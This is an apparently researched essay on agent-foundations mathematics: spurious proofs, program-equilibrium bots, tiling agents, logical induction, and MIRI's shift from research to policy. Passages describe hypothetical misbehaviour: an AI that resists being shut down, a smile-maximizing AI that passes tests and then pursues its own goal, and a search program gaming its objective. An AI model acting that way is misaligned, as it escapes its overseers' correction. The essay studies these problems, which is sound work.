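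A spurious proof can't always be recognised by its length. Slepnev pointed out that U could run a long calculation before paying the $10, which the genuine proof would have to follow and the spurious one could ignore. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent with two actions. The first yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the second yields 5. The agent takes the first action only if PA proves that it yields 10. Since PA is consistent, the first action would intuitively yield 10, but PA has a short proof that it would yield 0. If the agent took that action, PA would have proved that it yields 10 and therefore that PA is consistent, which only an inconsistent system can prove about itself.

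The agent could also give up on finding the best action. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein's note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, explains that the tiling agent avoids the problem because it needs a proof only about the action it takes. An agent that accepts any payoff of at least 7 is equally safe, though such agents may accept absurd plans. The problem returns for an agent with a fallback option that it gives up only for something provably better. If the fallback is the $10, the agent might prove that the $10 pays 1 and take the $5 instead. A self-modifying agent that keeps its current program until it can prove that another is better makes the same kind of comparison. Unless its designers find a safe way to state that comparison, a spurious proof about its current program could lead it to adopt a worse successor.

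### FairBot and PrudentBot

Proofs about an agent's own choice cause trouble in the five-and-ten problem, but similar proofs can help agents cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a version of the game in which each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

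Economists already knew one way to cooperate in this game. CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots get 2 each, and a player who switches to another program gets at most 1. But CliqueBot defects even against a program that differs from it only in a variable name. Simulating the opponent doesn't solve this, because two programs that simulate each other may never finish.

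FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. As long as PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates. Slepnev proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other, which isn't obvious, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look self-consistent.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. If PA proves A, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each half, so PA can combine these facts into

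□(A and B) → (A and B).

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B", so both programs find the proof they need and cooperate. The FairBots need the implication "if PA proves it, then it is true" for only this one statement, and their rules make that implication true. The parent in the tiling problem needed such an implication for every statement its child might prove, which is impossible.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different proof systems. But FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could defect and get 3. PrudentBot corrects this by cooperating only if two conditions hold:

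- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

The second condition needs the stronger system because a program like FairBot defects against DefectBot only when there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't rule out such a proof, since it can't prove that it is consistent. The payoffs to FairBot and PrudentBot are:

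| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Barasz and colleagues defended exploiting CooperateBot, which may look unkind, by noting that almost anything could count as a CooperateBot. A cold virus could in principle mutate and make its host sicker, but nobody feels obliged to infect their friends to repay it for not doing so.

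No program, PrudentBot included, can be the best against every opponent. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results meant that intelligent, rational agents would cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and answered, "In a word, no, not yet." The players would need a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and perhaps an unmanageable amount of computation.

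### Cooperation with limited proofs

Real programs have to stop searching at some point, so suppose FairBot looks only at proofs of at most k symbols. Each program seems to need a proof that the other will find a proof, and so on without end. No proof of limited length could contain this endless chain, so one might expect both programs to defect.

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who worked at MIRI, showed that they cooperate if k is large enough. His *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) deals with a statement φ(k) that depends on a number k. In a simplified form, the theorem says that if PA proves

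"if φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ(k) is true"

for every sufficiently large k, then PA proves φ(k) itself for every sufficiently large k. For the FairBots, φ(k) is the statement that both cooperate when their limit is k. The general proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k. A limit of a million takes only seven digits to write, so the proof eventually fits within the limit. Finding it could still be hopelessly slow, as with the Gödel machine's search.

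Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, verified bounded results of this kind in Lean. They also settled the open problem of what happens when the bounded FairBot, which they call DupocBot (for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), plays CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program's code produces the other program. The same swap turns any valid proof in their system into another of the same length, so the two programs must play opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

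Two DupocBots with a large enough limit cooperate, so by symmetry two CupodBots with the same limit defect, even though each CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

### Language models that read each other's code

People who write such programs often use cruder methods than proof search. In a tournament described in the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), many entrants wrote programs that searched the opponent's code for a piece of text that signalled cooperation. Language models are another alternative to proof, because they can read code and predict what it will do.

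In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the programs' names were hidden, and 84 percent when nearly all meaningful names were scrambled. Newer models would probably do better, but their predictions still wouldn't provide the guarantee that a proof does. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a defector, whereas a program that relied on the predictions in this study would sometimes misjudge its opponent.

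They also had the model Kimi K2 write programs for ten successive games, with each player seeing the other's previous program. The programs mostly analysed their opponent's code in the first game and did so much less later. The model still adapted to what it had seen when it wrote the next program between games. In the prisoner's dilemma, it settled on simple strategies that reward cooperation and punish defection. Players instructed to use deception gained little from it. None of the programs used formal proof.

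Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that receive only a probability distribution over the opponent's possible code, instead of the code itself. A version of DupocBot cooperates if enough probability falls on programs that provably cooperate, but a defector that looks like one of those programs can exploit it. If both players can always change what their programs do without the other noticing, mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. In the paper's experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible.

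### A successor as a partner

In two posts of June 2017, Slepnev connected cooperation with goal stability. *Self-modification as a game theory problem* argues that an agent faces the same difficulty when it meets another AI as when it builds a successor. In both cases, it must make sure that an agent as complex as itself will act in ways that serve its goals. He concluded that any good theory of cooperation between AIs would also be a theory of stable self-modification, and that neither problem could be much easier than the other.

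His other post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, tests the idea on a toy problem. A program X may be asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those programs accept, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser.

X could win by refusing all successors, which resembles always defecting, or by accepting only exact copies, as CliqueBot does. If it accepted only programs that PA proves to be winners, it would reject its own copy, because PA can't prove that X is a winner. Slepnev's first attempt to imitate FairBot was to accept Y if PA proves

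"if X is a winner, then Y is a winner".

This fails badly because X accepts every program, including the losers. If PA proves the statement, then X accepts Y. Since a winner accepts only winners, the statement is then true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves the statement for every Y.

His second rule counts the steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X always accepts chocolate, and accepts a program Y only if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X can't lose in one step, so if PA is sound, no successor it accepts can either. X therefore can't lose in two steps, so neither can its successors, and the same argument extends to any number of steps. X also accepts exact copies of itself, since a copy can't lose sooner than X.

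The second rule blocks the circular argument because accepting a successor uses up a step. If X is safe for ten steps, it follows only that an accepted successor is safe for nine. Parametric polymorphism also pairs a loss of trust with the passing of a step, though Slepnev wasn't sure how closely the two methods were related.

The toy problem supports his analogy, but it also shows that a method for cooperation may need changes before it works for successors. One commenter pointed out that self-modification has an advantage, because an AI knows what code it has written for its successor, whereas a stranger could show it fake source code. The successor may still be too complex for its builder to predict, which was the original difficulty.

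None of this work explains which goals an agent should have. Slepnev stipulated that winners say yes to chocolate, and the same rule would work as well if the question were whether to poison a reservoir. The designer also chooses the payoffs in the five-and-ten problem, while FairBot and PrudentBot don't refer to payoffs. Two paperclip maximizers using PrudentBot's rule would cooperate as reliably as two Friendly AIs using it.

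## Replacing proof with probability: logical induction and later tiling results

The tiling agent and FairBot act only on what they can prove. A real agent would have to act on guesses, including guesses about mathematics. It could read every line of its successor's code and still not know what the successor would do if it didn't have time to run the code. It might resolve that uncertainty by thinking for longer, but not by observing the world.

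Researchers call this *logical uncertainty*, and standard probability theory can't represent it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd decimal digit of π. Suppose the digit is a 7. In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever Q is true, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. By the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation.

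Giving up proof has a drawback, because new evidence can overturn a probable conclusion but not a proved one. An agent that approves a successor as probably safe therefore needs a reason to think that later judgements will improve on its present ones, which they may contradict.

Replacing proof with probability is attractive because Löb's theorem may no longer be an obstacle. Demski and colleagues credit Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Its derivation relies in part on the rule that if X and "if X then Y" are both provable, Y is provable too. This rule fails if "provable" is replaced by "at least 95 percent probable", because two premises at 95 percent guarantee only 90 percent for the conclusion.

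### A language that describes its own probabilities

The first attempt dealt with an older limit, which the logician Alfred Tarski proved in 1936. He showed that a consistent formal language that includes arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", which is true exactly when it isn't. This limit makes it hard for an agent to state that whatever its successor believes is true.

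At a workshop in November 2012, Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, worked on this with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. They replaced truth with a function P that gives every sentence a probability, and the language has a symbol for P itself. Their *reflection principle* covers every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

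if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

An agent that gives rain a probability of 0.3 is therefore certain that this probability lies between 0.29 and 0.31, or in any narrower range around 0.3. The principle doesn't make the agent certain that the probability is exactly 0.3.

This small imprecision is what defuses the liar. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 0.5".

- If P(G) were 0.4, the agent would be certain that P(G) is less than 0.5. That is what G states, so P(G) would have to be 1.
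- If P(G) were 0.6, the agent would be certain that P(G) is more than 0.5, so P(G) would have to be 0.
- If P(G) is exactly 0.5, there is no contradiction. The agent knows that P(G) is extremely close to 0.5 but not whether it is below.

With perfect knowledge of its own probabilities, the agent would see in the third case that G is false, and the paradox would return.

Christiano proposed using a fixed-point theorem to show that a suitable P exists. Yudkowsky, in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), thought the result might be a fundamental triumph over Tarski's theorem, but he noted that the proof gives no way to compute P. The principle also lets an agent know its beliefs without giving it any reason to trust them. An agent can know that it assigns 99 percent probability to a statement even when the statement is false.

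By January 2015, when MIRI released Fallenstein and Soares's report on Vingean reflection, the question was how an agent could reason reliably about future versions of itself whose actions it couldn't predict because they were much more intelligent. Standard expected utility theory doesn't help, because it assumes the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and so has nothing to gain from a better thinker.

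### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and his co-authors at MIRI dropped that assumption. They imagined a market in which every mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share prices are the reasoner's probabilities. If the reasoner assigns a conjecture a probability of 75 percent, anyone can buy or sell shares in it at 75 cents.

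A slow *deductive process* runs alongside the market and outputs theorems. By day n, for example, it might have output every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner has to set sensible prices before the proofs arrive.

Traders try to profit from bad prices. Each day a trader sees the prices so far and places orders. It is efficient if it follows a program whose running time on day n is polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues valued a trader's holdings under every assignment of true or false to sentences that is consistent with the theorems announced so far, and called each resulting value a plausible net worth. A trader *exploits* the market if its plausible net worth, over all days, is bounded below but not above. A reasoner satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no efficient trader exploits the market.

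If a market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader could exploit it by buying one share a day. If the deductive process output the theorem on day 10, the trader would have risked about $5 by then and would gain another 50 cents every day afterwards. This counts as exploitation because the trader's profit would grow without limit while its risk stayed bounded.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B separately. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 in total. Once the deductive process outputs "A or B", the shares are together worth at least $10 under every remaining truth assignment.

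Let sentence n be "the digit of π at position 10ⁿ is a 7". The sentence is quick to write, but known methods of finding the digit take far too long for a trader to use on day n. Suppose a tenth of these digits are 7s and the market prices each sentence at 30 cents. A trader can sell a share in one sentence after another, waiting for earlier digits to be settled so that it never has too much at stake. It collects 30 cents each time and pays out $1 one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents. At a price of 4 cents, a buyer would make 6 cents on average. Only a price close to 10 cents gives neither side a lasting profit, so a logical inductor's prices settle near 10 cents. When the deductive process works out a digit, the price of that sentence goes to $1 if the digit is a 7 and to zero otherwise.

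This assumes that the digits look random to every efficient trader. If some quick method could pick out positions where 7s are more common, a trader would use it, and the prices would have to change.

The prices can also become accurate long before a proof is available. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can't prove this in general. PA can still prove it for each input, since running the program on that input gives a proof. Once a logical inductor learns the pattern, it gives the nth case a probability near 1 by day n, even if running the program on that input would take a billion years.

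### How the algorithm sets its prices

It isn't obvious that any computable market can satisfy the criterion, because the traders react to the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues required each trader's orders to change continuously as prices change. A trader that buys a share at a low price and sells at a high one must therefore do neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many sentences at once.

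The algorithm merges the efficient traders into one "trading firm". It adds more of them each day, limits each to a budget, and gives later ones less weight. On day n, it searches for prices at which the firm could gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The firm's total gain is therefore at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. If an efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so no efficient trader can.

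The search is infeasible in practice because the algorithm tries lists of prices one after another and checks each against every combination of truth values for the sentences the firm trades. With 100 sentences, a single list requires about 10³⁰ checks. Garrabrant and colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Trust in later beliefs

A logical inductor handles the liar paradox much as Christiano's function P does, but it could in principle be run. If sentence n is "on day n, the price of this sentence will be below 80 cents", the price on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compared this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how likely you are to have less than 80 percent confidence in this very claim at 10 tomorrow morning. Becoming confident in the claim should make you doubt it, and vice versa, so your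 confidence ends up too close to 80 percent for you to guess what the scanner will show.

The inductor also learns a limited trust in PA. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor comes to assign probability near 1 to the statement that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the inductor never becomes certain that PA has no such proof of any length.

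For tiling, the most useful property is *self-trust*. Roughly, it is

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

Suppose a logical inductor now assigns a probability of 20 percent to the claim that a certain control program never opens a dam. Its probability for the claim, given that it will assign more than 95 percent after another month of thinking, is already at least 95 percent. By Löb's theorem, a proof-based agent can't prove that a future proof of the claim would guarantee its truth unless it can already prove the claim.

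Paradoxical sentences require an exception. Let φ be the sentence "my later probability for φ will be below 0.5". If the later probability is exactly 0.5, φ is false, so an inductor given that fact should assign φ a probability near 0. The theorem therefore uses a slightly blurred threshold. Given only that the later probability is extremely close to 0.5, the inductor assigns φ a probability of about 0.5.

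All these properties hold in the long run, and nobody has a useful bound on how long that is. Early prices can be nonsense. Garrabrant and colleagues allowed that on day 17 the inductor might give B a probability of 1 percent and "A and B" 12 percent. The criterion also permits any finite loss, so a trader may take a million dollars from the market as long as its winnings eventually stop growing. That standard is reasonable for studying good reasoning in the limit, but a single bad judgement about a successor might be enough for an AI to lose its goals for good. The inductor also makes no decisions, even about which questions to think about first, so a theory of tiling has to add an agent that acts on its probabilities.

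### Leaving one's later self alone

In *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (2018), Diffractor, a pseudonymous contributor to MIRI's research forum discussions, set out conditions under which an agent that maximizes expected utility would tile. A logical inductor meets some of these conditions in the limit. Diffractor warned that the proof might have serious problems and asked readers to attack it.

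In March 2025, Demski and colleagues took a simpler approach, leaving logical uncertainty aside at first. They defined one stage of an agent as *trusting* another if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the chance. A set of properties tiles if, in an agent with those properties, earlier stages trust later ones. This definition of trust also covers a person deciding whether to trust an AI.

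Their agents follow updateless decision theory. A puzzle called counterfactual mugging illustrates why. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $45. An agent that updates on seeing heads refuses, because paying can now only lose it $10. If it thought about this before the toss, it would want to modify itself to pay, so it doesn't trust its later self. An updateless agent pays because it evaluates each action by the beliefs it held before the toss.

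In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at the start, with an action for every situation. One can easily show that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as it affects the outcome only through its behaviour. But because it makes every decision at the start, it has no smarter later self to trust.

In the more interesting version, the agent chooses an action only when it faces a situation, and it can have reason to modify itself. Suppose someone offers the agent a red and a green button, then erases its memory of the choice, offers them again, and tells it this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for one of each. If it thinks its other self will press red with 90 percent probability, it expects $4.50 from red and $1 from green, so it presses red. It would have done better to rewire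 itself to press green.

Demski and colleagues' main theorem rules such cases out by assumption. It states that an agent of this kind never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to its best ordinary one, if five conditions hold:

- A modification can force only one future choice, and that choice can't be another modification.
- Forcing a choice has the same expected result as making that choice freely.
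- The agent knows that its later self will use the same decision rule.
- It expects the later action that looks best on its own to be the best one in combination with its present action too.
- It expects to gain at least as much by leaving the later choice to its decision rule as it would from the best choice it can name now.

Suppose a robot could solder its circuits in the morning so that it will take the tunnel if it rains that afternoon. It now values the tunnel at 8 and the bridge at 6. By the last condition, it expects at least 8 from letting its later self decide, so it gains nothing by soldering. A robot that expected its later self to choose badly and get only 7 would solder its circuits.

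The agent doesn't have to know which route it will take, so the theorem allows for Vingean reflection. But the last condition, which Demski and colleagues call "Faith in Joint Argmax", assumes much of the trust that needs explaining. They compared it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and admitted that it comes close to violating the Vingean principle that an agent can't foresee what a smarter successor will do. They also called the restrictions on modification severe.

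Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees less than the goal stability Yudkowsky wanted. It compares options by the agent's own expectations, which may be wrong. It doesn't rule out accidents, or a modification that the agent considers exactly as good as staying unchanged. It also holds for any utility function, good or bad.

Logical induction fits badly with updatelessness, though it seems a natural source for the beliefs these agents need. An updateless agent relies on the beliefs it started with, and a logical inductor's first beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues sketched further conditions that might let the agent benefit from its later thinking, and conjectured that a tiling theorem would follow.

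### Learning to trust oneself on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to their paper, replaces the strongest condition with something an agent could learn. It shows that if the agent underestimates its later choice by at most ε, a self-modifying action can look better than the best ordinary one by at most ε, so the argument doesn't amplify the error.

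The next step is to make the error shrink. The agent considers hypotheses that each recommend actions and predict a payoff, and it tests those predictions. Combined with a suitable form of logical induction, this testing reduces the average advantage the agent sees in modifying itself to zero over many rounds. The agent must observe its rewards accurately. The main version also assumes that what the agent does in one situation carries no information about what it would do in another. To avoid this last assumption, the paper suggests that the agent either settle for a weaker kind of optimality or commit itself to exploring all its options.

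An agent's average error can fall to zero even if it never stops making mistakes. If it badly misjudged its later self in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it would make only seven such mistakes in the first million rounds, and its average error would be tiny and keep falling. This hardly matters for an agent that can recover from each mistake. But if a single modification could replace the agent's goals, there might be no later rounds in which to learn from the mistake, and a requirement to explore every option would increase that risk.

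### A return to proof

Some researchers still work on tiling without probability. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) returns to Slepnev's chocolate problem. In the obvious design, the program accepts a successor if it can prove that this successor and all later ones will take the chocolate, but Löb's theorem then prevents it from accepting a copy of itself.

James Payor changed what the program has to prove. Call X *good\** if it takes the chocolate and, for every successor Y that it accepts, there is a proof that Y is good\*. The program accepts a successor if it finds a proof that the successor is good\*. To accept its own copy, it needs to prove

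for every Y, if □(Y is good\*), then □(Y is good\*).

This is trivially true, so the program accepts the copy. It also accepts every successor the obvious design would accept. The earlier difficulty came from inferring that a statement is true because a proof of it exists, and the new program never makes that inference.

Payor's program proves only that each successor will come with a proof. Concluding that the whole chain takes the chocolate also requires the proof system to be sound, which the program can't establish, so a person who trusts the system has to draw that conclusion from outside. The method is also fragile. A program that accepts a successor on finding a proof that a proof exists should be just as safe, but Payor's program rejects it. Payor noted that someone called Giles had proposed the idea 13 years earlier, and presented the post as a small step towards better foundations.

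A reader suggested requiring only that each generation be very likely to keep the property, with the risks shrinking fast enough that their total stays small. Payor agreed that a realistic system might need high probabilities, but thought that logic should be able to do anything here that probability can, once researchers find some missing pieces. He also asked why anyone should trust the probabilities on questions of safety. The best answer he knew was logical induction, but as he understood it, an adversary could still distort its beliefs by any finite amount.

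## Why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave up the programme

By 2025, when Payor and Demski's group published their tiling results, MIRI no longer treated mathematics of this kind as its main task. It had changed course in stages, and its leaders explained most of the changes in public. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, outlined the whole history in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024):

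| Years | Main effort |
|---|---|
| From 2000 | Building smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, in the belief that greater intelligence brings greater morality |
| From about 2003 | Working out how to make such an AI Friendly |
| About 2006 to 2012 | Building communities concerned with clear thinking and with threats to humanity's survival |
| From 2013 | Agent foundations, the mathematics of reasoning agents |
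| 2017 to 2020 | New research directions that relied more on engineering |
| 2021 to 2022 | Looking for a better plan and writing up its views |
| From 2023 | Policy and public communication |

On this account, the mathematics of trustworthy agents was MIRI's main effort for only about four years, although some of it continued afterwards.

### The plan in 2013 and 2014

In October 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, met three people who doubted its strategy: Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher; and Dario Amodei, a scientist who later co-founded Anthropic. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky summed up the mission as "just go do it", since nobody else seemed to be doing it. MIRI would recruit people who could map the theoretical problems blocking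 a Friendly AI, and raise the money to pay them. Another project could build the AI, but only if it had put safety first from the beginning. Yudkowsky had never had much hope of handing a set of results to an ordinary AGI project thirty years later.

Yudkowsky expected about a tenth of the work to go into specifying the AI's goal, and the rest into building the AI so rigorously that the goal kept working through every round of self-improvement. But he wanted proof only for the core that controlled self-modification, which needed "something that always works, because it is like theorem-proving". He thought logic suited transistors but not the outside world, so the AI would reason about the world with probabilities and could get some of its beliefs from ordinary statistical learning.

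Steinhardt would have put more trust in statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky replied with the example of an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. While it can get people to smile only by making them happy, it passes every one of 10,000 tests. Once it can produce smiley faces directly, it covers everything with them. Steinhardt and Amodei found this AI implausibly stupid, because a system with such a brittle picture of people would never become that capable. Yudkowsky answered that the AI understood the difference between happiness and a smile perfectly well, but its goal had always been smiles, and the programmers had guessed wrong because they could see only its behaviour.

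He still worried more about damaged goals than about false beliefs. If an accident changed a tenth of an AI's utility function, he said, nothing in the world would show the AI that anything was wrong, even with the other nine-tenths intact.

He was surprisingly relaxed about the Löbian obstacle. He had publicized it because it was defined clearly enough for other people to work on, unlike almost everything else in the field. He thought the eventual theory might avoid it, and when Steinhardt pressed him, he said the obstacle would probably turn out to be irrelevant.

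In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) turned the plan into a research agenda. They wanted agents that reliably pursue the goals they are given, a way to specify good goals, and agents that let programmers correct mistakes. Most of the questions they thought people could start work on immediately were about reliability. Those questions covered agents that are part of the world they reason about, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection.

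The agenda argued that testing was not enough. It gave the example of a search program that Bird and Layzell had set to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, in 2002. The program instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. To trust a system that might do such things with superhuman ingenuity, the agenda argued, people need to know exactly what problem it is meant to solve and exactly why it should solve it. The agenda was meant for work on the first question, which could start at once, while the second had to wait until somebody had a practical design.

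The agenda didn't promise a proof about a real machine. Soares and Fallenstein left out program verification because many others were working on it. They also assumed that smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away, but acknowledged the danger that somebody might build it before anyone had the theory.

### An attempt to replace the foundations

In 2017 MIRI started a second line of research, which Soares (2018) described in *2018 Update*. By then, most progress in AI came from neural networks trained by gradient descent, a method that adjusts a network's numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted a different foundation for AI that would be as widely applicable but transparent from the start. It wrote software to test its ideas and kept nearly all the details secret. It also continued its older agent-foundations work.

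Soares said that both lines of work aimed at "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. As a ten-year-old, he had been confused about how infinity plus eight could still be infinity, but by twenty he had learned concepts from mathematics that cleared this up. MIRI hoped to develop similar concepts for words like "optimization" and "aiming" and pass them on to whoever built AGI, a much more modest goal than building a provably Friendly AI itself.

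Soares reported that he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling problem while working on something else, though he was putting little time into writing papers. He wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to die out soon.

The project lasted about two more years. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), published that December, Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep their main efforts on it. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was flawed. Some staff left and others tried to rescue parts of the work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) summarised the outcome as "less concrete progress than we expected".

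This announcement was about the work begun in 2017, though people sometimes treat it as the end of the proof-based programme. The same update recommended new theoretical work, including Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a theory of where an agent stops and its environment starts.

### From research to policy

Yudkowsky himself had become much more pessimistic. In a September 2021 chat with invited guests, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, someone asked what he would have researchers work on if the choice were his. He first answered that he didn't know. He called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone.

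Yudkowsky set out his reasons in June 2022 in a long list, which MIRI's *AGI Ruin* reproduces in revised form. One entry in the list concerns a problem he had put to Steinhardt in their 2013 conversation. He had asked how to build an AI that wants to stack red blocks as high as possible but won't put a hand in the way when somebody reaches for its off switch. In 2022 he reported that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that lets people shut it down without trying to get itself shut down. He also gave up on coherent extrapolated volition, his 2004 proposal, as a goal for the first AGI, because he considered it too complicated to write by hand or to teach on a first attempt.

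During 2023 MIRI made policy and communication its priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon announced the change in January 2024. One reason he gave was that, after the release of ChatGPT, the public and politicians had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. An article by Yudkowsky, for example, was the most-read piece on *TIME*'s website for a week. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that MIRI had become less hopeful about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop.

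In December 2024, a member of MIRI's communications team wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, in reply to a question from Roko (2024), that the institute still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". It had also set up a team to study how governments could control AI. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that calls for a worldwide halt. They argued that developers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece.

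### Did the mathematics move too slowly?

MIRI's leaders gave three main reasons for losing hope in technical work, and the evidence for them is of very different quality.

One explanation is that progress was too slow. People outside MIRI cannot easily check this, because the institute kept most of its work from 2017 to 2020 private. Soares himself is unsure why the project failed, and if he and his colleagues simply carried it out badly, the failure is little evidence against the approach.

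The published mathematics has a better record. Between 2013 and 2016, researchers stated the Löbian obstacle, found partial ways around it, implemented one of them in a proof assistant and produced the theory of logical induction. This was quick progress for a handful of people, but hardly any of it brought a usable AI closer. The agents in the theorems had unlimited time, or acted only on proofs, or needed more computing steps than any machine could take. Researchers had made much less progress on two of the agenda's three aims, specifying good goals and making agents accept correction. The failed search for a shutdown formula was part of the work on correction.

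Soares in 2020 and Bourgon in 2024 announced changes of course because they judged progress too slow, and neither cited Löb's theorem or any other mathematical result as a reason. Progress could still speed up. Soares and Fallenstein had recognised that delegating research to AI systems might achieve this, but they thought it risky to delegate a task before understanding it. An AI that is excellent at proving theorems would help most once somebody had stated the right theorem, and much of MIRI's difficulty was in working out what to state.

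### Systems whose goals nobody writes down

The property that Yudkowsky wanted to prove in 2010 assumes a written goal function, which a trained neural network does not have in its code. Its developers choose a training target, and gradient descent adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that training a network on a target, even an exact and simple one, does not make that target the network's own goal. He added that nobody knows a general method for putting a chosen goal inside such a system, or for checking that it is there.

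His example, which Soares had also used in 2018, is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but it produced people who like ice cream and video games and who invented birth control.

This reason contains two claims. The first, that nobody writes down a trained system's goals, describes how companies build these systems. It is enough to make the theorems useless for them, because a proof that an agent will preserve the goal G does not help if no one can say what a network's G is. The second, that the unknown goals will probably be lethal, has weaker support. Yudkowsky himself called humans "our one data point" for an optimization process that produced general intelligence. He foresaw the reply that gradient descent controls a network more tightly than evolution controlled our genes, but he gave that difference little weight.

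MIRI partly anticipated the success of machine learning. In 2013, Muehlhauser said that the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and other narrow methods. Yudkowsky anticipated less of it. He remarked that neural networks had lost, and Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky meant an older style of research that, in his view, celebrated not knowing how the networks worked. By 2021 he admitted that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little complicated design was needed to build systems with general abilities, and by how well they improved with more computing power.

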